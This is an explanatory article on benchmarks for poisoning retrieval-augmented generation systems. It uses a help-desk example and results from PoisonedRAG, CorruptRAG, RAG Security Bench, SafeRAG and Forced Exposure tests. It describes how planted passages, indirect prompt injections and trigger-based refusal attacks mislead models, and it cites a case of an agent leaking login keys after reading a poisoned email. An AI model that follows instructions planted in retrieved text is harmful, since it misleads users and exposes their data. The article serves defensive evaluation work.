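# What poisoning benchmarks tell developers about the robustness of retrieval-augmented generation

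## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where poisoned text enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, called the corpus, and a language model uses them to write an answer. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date, and it sometimes makes things up. RAG lets developers base answers on a company's current policies or this morning's news without retraining the model.

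A retrieval-augmented system uses text from its corpus to write answers, so anyone who can write to that corpus, or to the sources that feed it, can try to change the answers other people get. Poisoning benchmarks measure how well this works. Researchers plant false or hostile text in a test corpus, put questions to the system, and count how often the planted text misleads it.

### One question through the pipeline

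A company might run its help desk on RAG, with a corpus that contains its refund policy, product manuals, old support tickets and customer reviews. A customer asks, "How long do I have to get my money back?" The correct answer, 30 days, is in the refund policy.

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. In the workflow described in Microsoft's *RAG solution design and evaluation guide*, a data pipeline splits each document into chunks, adds fields such as a title or keywords, computes an embedding for each chunk, and stores the result in a search index. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a trained encoder assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Developers can set the chunk size. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to a commercial service of this kind, gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part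 of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. With these defaults, most of the text in a long document appears in two chunks, so a paragraph that an attacker inserts will usually appear in two as well.

When the question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it too and compares that vector with the vector of every chunk. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

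The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The retriever computes these scores and returns the k best matches, called the top-k. Matching by meaning can find text that shares no words with the question. In an example from OpenAI, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has no keywords in common with it but scores 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares 40% of its keywords and scores 28%. An attacker's text can therefore compete with the refund policy without copying its wording.

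Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retrieved chunks. The retriever can search millions of chunks quickly because it encodes the question and each chunk separately. The reranker reads the two together, which takes too long for more than a short list. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test pipeline built for product search, in which the retriever passes ten documents to the reranker and the best five go on to the language model. OpenAI's file-search tool rewrites the user's question, searches by keyword and by meaning, reranks the results, and by default gives the model at most 20 chunks. The language model then receives the operator's standing instructions, the question and the selected chunks, and writes the reply.

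### What one false passage changes

Suppose the help desk uses k = 3 and no reranker, and that the best matches for the refund question, with invented similarity scores, are the refund policy (0.71), a returns FAQ (0.64) and an old ticket about a late refund (0.58). An outsider then posts a product review with the claim that the company has extended its refund period to 90 days. The company indexes reviews, so the review becomes a chunk, with a similarity of 0.69. When the next customer asks the question, the model receives the policy, the review and the FAQ as context, and the old ticket drops out. The model, the operator's instructions and the question have not changed, but the context now contains two claims about the refund period, and nothing in the pipeline described so far marks one of them as the company's own.

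*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists reviews and support tickets among the ways poisoned text can enter, and notes that a single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds editors, indexers, third-party documents and internal contributors. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced targeted attacks of this type on RAG, mentions Wikipedia edits, fake news and malicious websites as sources of poisoned text in corpora built from the web. It cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

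Corpus poisoning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the false text can affect the model's output only when the retriever returns it. In training-data poisoning, an attacker instead alters the parameters by tampering with the examples the model learns from.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested this dependence by adding poisoned text and then removing it, using 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. Injecting five passages per question introduced the attacker's claim into 90 answers that had not contained it before. Removing the passages reversed 87 of those 90 changes. With the passages present, 92 answers contained the claim in total, and for 91 of them a single passage was enough to produce it. So one bad text can be enough, as in the review example, at least for short factual questions.

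A reranker placed between the retriever and the model can lower or raise an attack's success rate. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text produced the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, with a small open model writing the answers. When they added a reranker trained only on harmless data, the rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8% for one standard attack and from 67.2% to 2.4% for an attack that plants instructions. They also appended the target question to every candidate, which removed the advantage of poisoned text that repeats it. In tests by Yin and colleagues with a fixed list of candidates, reranking instead raised the attackers' success by 16.5 points on average, and the cut from ten documents to five then lowered it by 4.6. Their reranker was a general language model, so planted instructions could work on it directly. Developers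 therefore need to know which kind of reranker was tested when they read that reranking protects a system.

### What attackers want

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks in its test suite, RAG Security Bench, by three goals: a chosen wrong answer, a refusal, and a refusal that depends on a trigger. Poisoned text can also contain hostile instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection, which *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies.

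| Attack | What the attacker wants from the help desk |
|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | The answer "90 days" to the refund question |
| Denial of service | "I don't know" in reply to the refund question |
| Trigger-based denial of service | A refusal whenever a question contains a chosen word, such as "warranty" |
| Indirect prompt injection | Obedience to an order in the retrieved text, such as sending customers to an outside website |

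The categories overlap. An attacker can use an instruction to get a chosen wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues class two such attacks as targeted poisoning. The difference still matters when choosing a defense, because a false sentence about refund periods looks like any other sentence on the subject, while an order addressed to the model looks odd in a product review. If the system can also take actions, the fourth case can do much more harm than a wrong answer. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single poisoned email led an AI agent to leak the user's login keys in over 80% of trials.

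### What attackers know

Benchmarks also differ in how much they let the attacker know. A white-box attacker has the internal parameters of some component, and a black-box attacker does not. Zou and colleagues apply the terms to the retriever. Their black-box attacker can neither see its parameters nor query it, while their white-box attacker has the parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a publicly available retriever. Other groups define the terms differently. For Yang and colleagues, the white-box attacker knows the reranker but nothing about the retriever. For Chang and colleagues, a black-box attacker may query the embedding model through its public interface, which is much more access than Zou's black-box attacker has. Two scores labeled "black-box" may therefore come from attackers of different strength. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker cannot query the system and does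 not know how it processes documents, including how it splits them.

To plant "90 days" where it will affect answers, an attacker also has to guess what customers will ask. Ten of the thirteen attacks in the suite by Zhang and colleagues, all but the three trigger attacks, assume that the attacker knows the target question in advance. This assumption is mild for a help desk, where thousands of people ask about refunds in much the same words, but strong for a research assistant that gets a new question every time. *MIRAGE* (2025) drops it and gives the attacker one document and no knowledge of users' questions or even their topics. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of 64 attack papers pursue open-ended targets of this sort (some of them steal records instead of changing answers), compared with only 1 of 15 evaluation papers.

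### The basic measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the output meets the benchmark's test for the attacker's goal. For targeted poisoning with M target questions:

ASR = (number of target questions on which the output gives the attacker's answer) / M

Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%. If the help desk's correct answer is "30 days" and the attacker wants "90 days", the first counts toward accuracy and the second toward ASR. "Please contact our staff" and "14 days" count toward neither. Under one attack in the suite by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 27% and ASR was 62%, so about a tenth of the answers were neither correct nor the attacker's. The team used only target questions for which the system did not give the attacker's answer before the attack.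 Without that check, ASR would count some of the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

Two more numbers measure how well a defense detects poisoned passages. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that the detector fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean passages that it wrongly flags. Suppose the help desk's corpus has 10 poisoned passages and 1,000 clean ones, and a detector flags 8 of the poisoned passages and 20 of the clean ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 2%, but 20 of the 28 passages it flags are clean because the corpus contains far more clean passages than poisoned ones.

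Developers can usually lower a detector's miss rate by moving its threshold, but this raises the false-positive rate. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested a filter that flags passages that are too similar in meaning. They used groups of poisoned passages that support the same false answer in different words. At a threshold of 0.90, the filter missed 1.4% of the poisoned groups and flagged 12.1% of clean pairs on the same topic. At 0.99, it missed 98% of the poisoned groups and flagged 0.2% of the clean pairs. The 0.90 threshold would be a nuisance at the help desk because it could flag legitimate documents that are supposed to agree, such as the refund policy and the returns FAQ.

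### Entry, retrieval, adoption

For the bad review to mislead a customer, it has to get into the corpus, the retriever has to return it, and the model has to adopt its claim. Each event requires the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of harm = P(the text gets into the corpus)
× P(the system retrieves it, given that it is in)
× P(the model adopts it, given that the system retrieves it)

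The three terms are entry, retrieval and adoption. If the system has a reranker, a passage counts as retrieved only if it survives reranking and reaches the model. Retrieval and adoption correspond to Zou and colleagues' retrieval condition and generation condition, and a malicious text must meet both. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) apply all three terms to a related target, the notes that an AI assistant keeps about its user between conversations. They measure separately whether the assistant saves a planted note, whether it later retrieves the note, and whether it then acts on it.

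The three figures can be multiplied only if they all describe the same text and the same questions. Wording that makes a passage persuasive can also make it harder to find. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, attacks that order the model to ignore its task did best when the candidate list was held fixed. When the retriever had to find the altered documents, only 59.3% of them made its top ten. Careful wording can also make a passage easier to find. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares plainly written false passages with carefully crafted ones and splits the gap in ASR between them into a part due to retrieval and a part due to content. In one of its four system designs, the gap was 17.7 points and the retrieval part was 19.5, so the crafted text owed its whole advantage to being retrieved more often. The split is observational and shows no causal mechanism, but it suggests that a high ASR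 does not prove a text is convincing.

Most benchmarks assume that poisoned text gets into the corpus, which sets the probability of entry to 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can inject arbitrary text. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the likelihood of write access in a particular deployment "outside the scope of the evaluation". *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) studies what it calls the post-admission setting, in which the planted documents are already searchable. This assumption makes for a fair comparison of attacks, but it leaves out the step that a company can often control most. The help desk, for example, could stop indexing reviews. Research on defenses has the same gap. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers involve planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defense papers deal mainly with the integrity and origin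 of the corpus's contents. Measured entry rates can vary widely between models. Pulipaka and colleagues got planted notes into the memory of GPT-5.5 in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them only 15 times in a set of 200.

Some benchmarks also set the probability of retrieving poisoned text to 1. In Lee and Kim's Forced Exposure procedure, the model always gets six poisoned passages, two that support the correct answer and two fillers. This isolates how the model handles conflicting evidence, but it can't show how often such a mix would arise. Chang and colleagues tested how often planted hostile instructions were retrieved from eleven standard search collections. Ordinary questions never retrieved the planted text without special optimization, but retrieval came close to 100% with it. The probability of retrieval can therefore be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending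 on how much effort the attacker makes.

An attack success rate (ASR) of 60% means different things in different benchmarks. If the researchers put the poisoned passage directly into the model's context, 60% estimates only how often the model adopts it, and the developer still has to multiply by the probabilities that the passage enters the corpus and is retrieved. If the researchers only added the passage to the corpus and ran the retriever as usual, 60% already combines retrieval and adoption, and only the probability of entry is missing.

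## Standard attack suites and their results

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in 2025, set the pattern for most later attacks on RAG. The attack suites that followed run many attacks on the same questions, corpus and model, so the attacks' success rates are easier to compare than figures from separate papers.

### PoisonedRAG, the template

PoisonedRAG used three public question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 5.2 million, with questions that require facts from several passages, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from the web. The study drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question supporting that answer. The system retrieved five passages for each question and gave them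 to Google's PaLM 2. In the black-box version of the attack, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The rate for seven other models was between 88% and 98%.

The team attacked ten questions at a time, so only about one text in 54,000 was poisoned on NQ. Such a small share can be enough because the retriever returns the best matches regardless of how many poor matches are in the corpus. When the team moved the attack to a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

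Each poisoned passage has two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that misleads the model. In the black-box attack, the first part is a copy of the target question. On NQ, passages with both parts took up 96% of the context and produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Copies of the question alone filled the whole context but succeeded only 3% of the time, while the misleading text alone took up about half of the context and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the misleading text alone succeeded 100% of the time, so the copied question isn't always necessary.

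These shares of the context come from the F1 score, which papers on RAG poisoning commonly use to measure retrieval. It combines precision P, the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of planted passages that the system retrieves:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the fraction of retrieved passages that are poisoned.

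A share of 96% means that PaLM 2 was usually given no correct text. The headline result therefore mostly measures whether a model follows five passages that agree. When the team retrieved 50 passages on HotpotQA instead of five, poisoned text made up about a tenth of the context and the success rate fell to 41%. That is still high, though many of the other 45 passages may not have contained any information about the answer.

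The attack is also very narrow. When the team asked the poisoned NQ system 1,000 other questions, only 0.3% retrieved a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. A help-desk operator who spot-checks random questions would probably never notice that someone had poisoned the answer about refunds.

### CorruptRAG, with one passage

An attacker who can only post a product review would find it hard to plant five passages per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one. Its attack, CorruptRAG, compensates by disputing the correct answer as well as asserting the wrong one. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model reword the result so that it reads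 more like ordinary knowledge.

With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and five retrieved passages, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 97% and 95% of NQ questions, compared with 69% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one poisoned passage. The gap was wider with the larger GPT-4o, where the CorruptRAG versions succeeded on 89% and 85% of questions and PoisonedRAG on 52%. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rates.

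So an attacker doesn't need to supply most of the context. This weakens the natural defense of retrieving more text in the hope that accurate passages will outweigh the false one.

### RAG Security Bench

RAG Security Bench, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues released in May 2025, covers 13 attacks, 7 defenses and 15 datasets. Five of the datasets are standard: NQ, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD (questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The other ten are versions of these five with one of two amounts of correct text added to the corpus.

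The benchmark has 100 target questions per standard dataset for each of its three attack categories. The team drew 500 questions, set a target answer for each (either a wrong answer generated by GPT-4o-mini or "I don't know"), and sampled 100 that the clean system did not already answer that way. The categories use different questions because inserting a trigger often made the model reply "I don't know" even without poison. Scores can therefore be compared only within a category.

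By default, an open retriever called Contriever ranks passages by cosine similarity and returns the top five, and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether each answer matches the correct one or the attacker's, and it writes the misleading text for several of the attacks. This keeps a large suite cheap to run and consistent, but it makes many of the results depend on how one small model behaves. CorruptRAG does well in the bench, but five of the bench's eight authors also wrote the CorruptRAG paper.

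The simple attacks did at least as well as the elaborate ones. On NQ, black-box prompt injection succeeded on 94% of questions, while AGGD, a white-box attack that searches for the wording most similar to the question, succeeded on 51%. Among attacks that aim for a refusal, a plain instruction scored 85%, while a method that refines its text over many rounds scored 59%. Developers can start testing with the simple attacks.

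The ranking of the attacks is less stable than these gaps suggest. PoisonedRAG beat prompt injection by 97% to 62% in its original experiments on NQ, but lost to it by 62% to 94% in the bench. The two evaluations used different answering models, different models to write the poison and different similarity measures. Any claim that one attack is stronger than another therefore needs to specify the configuration.

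The benchmark also compares ten answering models, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted targeted attacks best. It tests seven defenses and finds none of them adequate.

### What more correct text does

The medium expansion adds five correct texts to the corpus for each target question, and the large one adds 30. For NQ, that means adding only 500 or 3,000 texts to a corpus of 2.7 million, but the results change greatly. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for six attacks, with the poisoned share of the context in parentheses.

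| Attack | NQ | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
| JamInject (an instruction to refuse) | 85% (75%) | 3% (6%) | 2% (2%) |
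| AgentPoison (a refusal on a trigger) | 99% (100%) | 5% (9%) | 3% (0%) |

The benchmark team must have planted five passages per question when testing CorruptRAG, because the reported F1 scores for CorruptRAG-AK are 0.95 on NQ and 1.00 on HotpotQA. With one planted passage and five retrieved, F1 cannot exceed 0.33. The CorruptRAG paper has the one-passage results.

The decline occurs mainly because correct passages fill the top five results and keep poisoned ones out of the model's context. In the original NQ corpus, most questions retrieve only one correct text, which leaves four places for poisoned ones. After the expansion, correct texts take most of those places. With five texts added, CorruptRAG-AS's share of the context drops to 7%, or about one poisoned passage for every three questions.

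Displacement explains only part of the decline. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts still made up 48% of the context, yet its success rate fell to 11%. The model received both answers and mostly gave the correct one. CorruptRAG-AK's texts made up a smaller share, 40%, but the attack succeeded on half of the questions, which fits its design as an attack on the correct answer. Extra correct text lowers the probability of retrieval for all of these attacks, but it lowers the probability of adoption much more for some than for others.

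The same pattern holds on the other datasets. CorruptRAG-AK fell from 96% to 66% and then 44% on MS MARCO, and from 99% to 47% and then 12% on HotpotQA.

This result would probably not carry over fully to a real corpus. The team put a copy of the target question at the start of every correct text they added, just as the attacker does with the poisoned texts, so the correct texts match the question unusually well. An FAQ page might match a question that closely, but a refund policy or a manual usually won't.

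The number of retrieved passages also matters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on NQ, adding five correct texts per question, but retrieved ten passages instead of five. PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, much as in the bench, while CorruptRAG-AS fell only from 97% to 80%, compared with a drop to 14% in the bench. Five correct texts can fill a context of five passages, but a context of ten still has room for the one poisoned passage that CorruptRAG needs. In the bench's own tests on the medium expansion of NQ, CorruptRAG also became more effective as the system retrieved more text.

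The choice of retriever can also undo the protection. With five correct texts added, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 15% of NQ questions with Contriever and 13% with another retriever, ANCE, but on 66% with a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO.

These results suggest that a topic is more vulnerable to poisoning when the corpus holds only one document on it. The help desk has one refund policy, so its situation resembles the original NQ corpus, where the top five retrieved texts usually contain one correct text. The first column of the table therefore applies to it, not the 3% in the last column. Facts that only one company can supply, such as its prices, deadlines and procedures, are often written down once, which leaves them much less protected than a fact about a famous person that appears on dozens of pages.

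A developer can check how many retrieved passages support the correct answer without running any attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues put each target question to the clean system and had GPT-4o-mini count the supporting passages among the five retrieved. A help desk could do the same for its hundred most common questions. Where only one passage supports the answer, adding more may help, but each copy has to be updated when the policy changes, or it becomes a false passage itself. An attacker can also add more passages. The benchmark limited the attacker to five, against as many as 30 new correct ones, but Zou and colleagues found that planting more passages made PoisonedRAG more successful when the system retrieved many texts.

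### Results that did not replicate

In the benchmark, three attacks scored well below their originally reported results. The reasons show which parts of a configuration a score depends on.

BadRAG and Phantom both aim to make the system refuse any question that contains a trigger. On NQ, BadRAG succeeded 35% of the time and Phantom never did. BadRAG's passages took up only 37% of the context, and the retriever never returned Phantom's. Zhang, Xin and colleagues traced this poor retrieval to cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. Without that division, a longer vector can raise a passage's score, and both attacks seem to depend on this. When the team switched to the dot product, BadRAG's success rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%.

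Changing one line in a configuration file, from cosine similarity to the dot product, can raise an attack's success rate from 0% to 97%. If an encoder gives every vector a length of 1, the two measures are identical, so the developer gets the safer behavior with either one. Both attacks stayed at 1% or below on the expanded NQ corpora, even with the dot product.

The benchmark ran PoisonedRAG's original code and measured an attack success rate of 62% on NQ, compared with the 97% originally reported. An exact repeat was impossible because PaLM 2 was no longer available. Poisoned text made up 96% of the retrieved context in both experiments, so the difference had to come from how the model handled that text.

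The team then varied the model that writes the misleading text and the model that answers. When GPT-4o-mini answered, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with poison written by GPT-4o-mini, 79% with poison from GPT-4 and 84% with poison from GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a text that worked within the maximum number of tries, which explains much of the gap with Zou and colleagues' results. With GPT-4 in both roles, as in one of the original tests, the team measured 80%, while Zou and colleagues had reported 97%, or 92% when people judged the answers. Different questions, prompts and model versions could account for the remaining difference.

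The team chose its default model based on cost. It estimated that running PoisonedRAG on NQ would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, and the bench has 15 datasets. A real attacker who wants to change the answer about refunds needs to target only one question, and at $96 for 100 questions, the better text from GPT-4.1 costs about a dollar per question. The 62% in the table is therefore a low estimate of what PoisonedRAG could do to this system.

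### Adaptive retrieval, conversations, images and agents

The experiments so far use the simplest design, retrieving once and then answering. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also ran their attacks, most of them unchanged, on six more elaborate designs. Most of these designs gave little protection against wrong answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ was 60% in a system that retrieves repeatedly until it finds an answer and 70% in one that splits the question into smaller ones. The question-splitting system did stop most refusal attacks, cutting JamInject's success rate from 85% to 2%.

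FLARE was the exception. It has the model answer from memory first and retrieves only if the model gave that answer a low probability. Under FLARE, PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% and prompt injection from 94% to 4%. The team concludes that adaptive retrieval, in which the system retrieves only when it judges retrieval necessary, is a promising defense, but the evidence for the general idea is mixed. Under Adaptive-RAG, which uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question needs retrieval, the figures for the same two attacks were 55% and 94%, almost the same as under the simple design.

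FLARE's protection comes from what the model learned in training. GPT-4o-mini learned much of the public trivia in NQ, but it can't have learned a company's current refund period. On the help desk, FLARE would either retrieve the poisoned passages or answer with the model's confident guess. FLARE also reduces accuracy where the corpus is good. On the large expansion of NQ, with PoisonedRAG's passages planted, it answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the simple design.

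Attacks succeeded less often in conversations. The team turned each target question into a five-turn dialogue that ends in a short follow-up with pronouns in place of names. The system rewrites the follow-up as a full question before retrieval. The new wording no longer matches the copy of the question in the poisoned text, and PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved context fell from 96% to 65%. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, and prompt injection's fell from 94% to 17%. The model that wrote the dialogues had seen the correct answers, so earlier turns may have contained hints that a real conversation would lack.

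Two of the conversation results show how attack success rate (ASR) can mislead. With GPT-4.1, prompt injection produced the attacker's answer only 4% of the time, but the system answered just 10% of the questions correctly, so a low ASR did not mean that users got good answers. In the trigger attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 70% of the questions, and the benchmark counted these refusals as successful attacks. The system had retrieved essentially no poisoned text, so the model was refusing for other reasons. Any test of refusal attacks therefore needs a run without poison on the same questions and setup.

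The benchmark tested systems that search images as well as text on 50 questions, with a corpus of about 480,000 image-text pairs. An adapted PoisonedRAG succeeded on 66% to 85% of the questions, depending on the model. These attacks reuse the image that the user will submit, which makes the poisoned entries easy to retrieve. An attacker could plausibly have a well-known product photo in advance, but probably not a picture that a customer has just taken.

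The agent tests make an even stronger assumption, which is that the attacker can write directly to the index. The agents look up similar past questions in a memory of 10,000 entries, and the attacker stores a false entry there with the target question's own vector as its key. Across seven models, an adapted PoisonedRAG succeeded on 25% to 67% of questions and CorruptRAG-AK on 51% to 94%. These figures don't apply to an outsider who can only submit text, because that attacker cannot set a vector directly.

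Zou and colleagues had earlier tested an agent that searches ordinary documents, which an outsider could more plausibly reach. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three datasets, well below its scores of over 90% on the simple design. The agent chooses its own search terms, which probably helps it resist the attack for the same reason that rewriting helps in conversations.

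### SafeRAG and suites from 2026

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argued in *SafeRAG* that filters and good models already stop many of the attacks in earlier benchmarks. They built, mostly by hand, four attacks that are harder to spot. The first floods the context with text that contains only part of the answer. The second makes small changes to correct passages so that they contradict the originals. The third inserts advertising into correct passages, and the fourth adds a fake safety warning that the evidence is unreliable. The test set has only 100 questions, in Chinese, about news from August and September 2024. Because the news was recent, a model could not just answer from memory, which makes SafeRAG closer to the help desk than NQ is.

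SafeRAG can insert the hostile text at three points: in the corpus, among the retrieved passages, or after a filter has run. A developer who compares the three can see which component stops an attack. Its measure of retrieval needs more care:

Retrieval accuracy = (recall of correct passages + 1 − recall of attack passages) / 2

A retriever scores 0.5 if it returns every correct passage and every attack passage, but also if it returns nothing, so the two recall figures are more informative separately. The SafeRAG team tested 14 retrievers, filters and models and found weaknesses to all four attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues object that SafeRAG doesn't thoroughly test the attacks other groups had already published, a gap their own benchmark fills.

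*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) uses harmful questions instead of planted false answers. It gives the model Wikipedia articles directly, with no retriever, and varies whether one of them contains the dangerous information. Llama-3.1-8B accurately answered 6% of the questions without documents and 41% when the answer was in the context. Ministral-3-8B answered 26% and 91% accurately under the same conditions. True text can evidently cause harm in a RAG system too, and a test for false answers would not detect that harm.

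Evaluations of planted falsehoods still use the 2024 template. *InceptionRAG* (2026) presents a new attack and compares it with PoisonedRAG and prompt injection. In April 2026, after reviewing 135 works, Xu and colleagues still listed standardized evaluation as a future goal.

### What the suites are good for

The suites are most useful when a developer holds the attacker fixed and changes one part of the system. For example, running the same BadRAG and Phantom attacks on the same questions, with only the similarity measure changed, showed clearly which setting is safer. The absolute numbers are less reliable because they depend on who wrote the poisoned texts, how many correct texts the corpus holds and how many passages the system retrieves. The answering models also date from 2025 or earlier.

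Small differences in these rates mean little because each test uses only 100 questions. A measured rate of 62% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 72%, so the benchmark's results of 62% for black-box PoisonedRAG and 64% for the white-box version are effectively tied. The team ran each test five times and found little variation, but every run used the same questions, so we can't tell how much a different hundred would have changed the result. Developers can compare two versions of a system more reliably by running both on the same questions and counting how many individual answers changed.

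A standard attack suite is also a good regression test, which a developer can rerun after every change to catch new faults. A new embedding model, a larger number of retrieved passages (k) or a cheaper answering model can each undo earlier protection without visibly changing the answers to ordinary questions. Recording the poisoned share of the context alongside the attack success rate (ASR) helps locate the fault. If the share jumps, the likely cause is the retriever or its settings; if the share is steady and ASR jumps, it is the answering model or its instructions.

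The poisoned passages in a benchmark need to be updated periodically. In the PoisonedRAG tests, using a better model to write the passages raised the attack success rate from 62% to 84% against the same answering model. A developer who reruns the same passages for two years might see steadily better scores even though real attacks, written with newer models, remain just as effective.

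## Tests that put poisoned text directly before the model

The attack suites measure retrieval and adoption together. To measure adoption alone, researchers can bypass the retriever. They put selected passages directly in the model's context and change only the poisoned ones between runs.

A developer testing the help desk could give the model a fixed context of ten chunks that always includes the refund policy, then ask about refunds with and without the false "90 days" review. This test bypasses the retriever, so any change in the answer comes from how the model handles the conflict.

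### Forced Exposure and its four outcomes

Lee and Kim call their version Forced Exposure. They asked five models 2,982 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and with each question they supplied six poisoned passages, two passages that support the correct answer, and two fillers. They sorted the answers into four outcomes. If the correct answer is "30 days" and the attacker wants "90 days", then "30 days" is correct, "90 days" is a hijack, "I don't know" is an abstention, and any other wrong answer, such as "14 days", is drift.

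| Model | Correct before the attack | Correct | Hijacked | Abstained | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 19% | 21% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 15% | 17% | 49% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 14% | 22% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 12% | 16% | 48% | 23% |

The last four columns give the results under Forced Exposure. Attack success rate (ASR) counts only hijacks, and by that measure Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B are equal. But Qwen2.5-72B abstained far more often, and GPT-OSS-120B gave far more wrong answers of its own. A help desk would much prefer Qwen2.5-72B, because "I don't know" sends the customer to the staff, while a wrong answer like "14 days" may cost the customer a refund.

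Part of that difference, however, comes from Lee and Kim's 256-token cap on GPT-OSS-120B's output, including its reasoning. The cap cut off between 14% and 23% of the model's answers on these questions, and the scoring counted those answers as drift. Without them, the model's drift would be close to that of the other four, so a developer should check for truncated answers before rejecting a model over its drift.

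The hijack rates are also much lower than most of the success rates in the attack suites. One reason is that the context always contains two passages with the correct answer. Another is that the prompt includes an example where the right reply is "Unknown", which makes abstaining easier. Some of the poisoned text was also weak. When Lee and Kim checked 100 groups of poisoned passages by hand, only 76 passed a strict test of whether they supported the false answer, and the hijack rate was 3.6 points higher on those 76. They fixed the mix of six, two and two in advance and tried no other, so the table covers only that balance of evidence.

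When the same poison went through a retriever, about four of the six passages reached the top ten, and Qwen2.5-72B abstained on 14% of the questions, down from 20% without poison. The planted text probably supplied answers to some questions that the model would otherwise have declined. Under Forced Exposure, with six poisoned passages and two correct ones, abstention rose to 36%, while hijacks rose only from 18% to 21%.

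### Following each question from clean to poisoned

Abstention and drift made up 52% to 71% of the answers before the attack and 47% to 66% when the poison went through a retriever. Most of these answers are ordinary failures on hard questions, under a strict scoring rule that accepts only an exact match. Lee and Kim stress the share under attack, and that ASR and accuracy don't distinguish between abstention and drift.

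To find out what the poison changed, Lee and Kim paired the two runs question by question. For the questions that a model first answered correctly, they computed rates such as

hijack rate among correct answers = (questions correct when clean and hijacked when poisoned) / (questions correct when clean)

Of the questions Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly at first, 30% stayed correct under Forced Exposure, 26% became hijacks, 31% became abstentions and 12% drifted. Llama-3.1-70B abstained on 46% and drifted on 10%. These figures measure the damage better than the totals do, because they leave out questions the model could not answer anyway.

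The pairing also shows that about two fifths of Qwen2.5-72B's hijacks fell on questions that it had previously declined or answered wrongly. The model answered 46.7% of all questions correctly at first, and 26.2% of those became hijacks. That is about 12% of all questions, while the total hijack rate was 21%. A measure of lost correct answers would miss the remaining hijacks, even though a user who gets the attacker's answer instead of "I don't know" has been harmed too.

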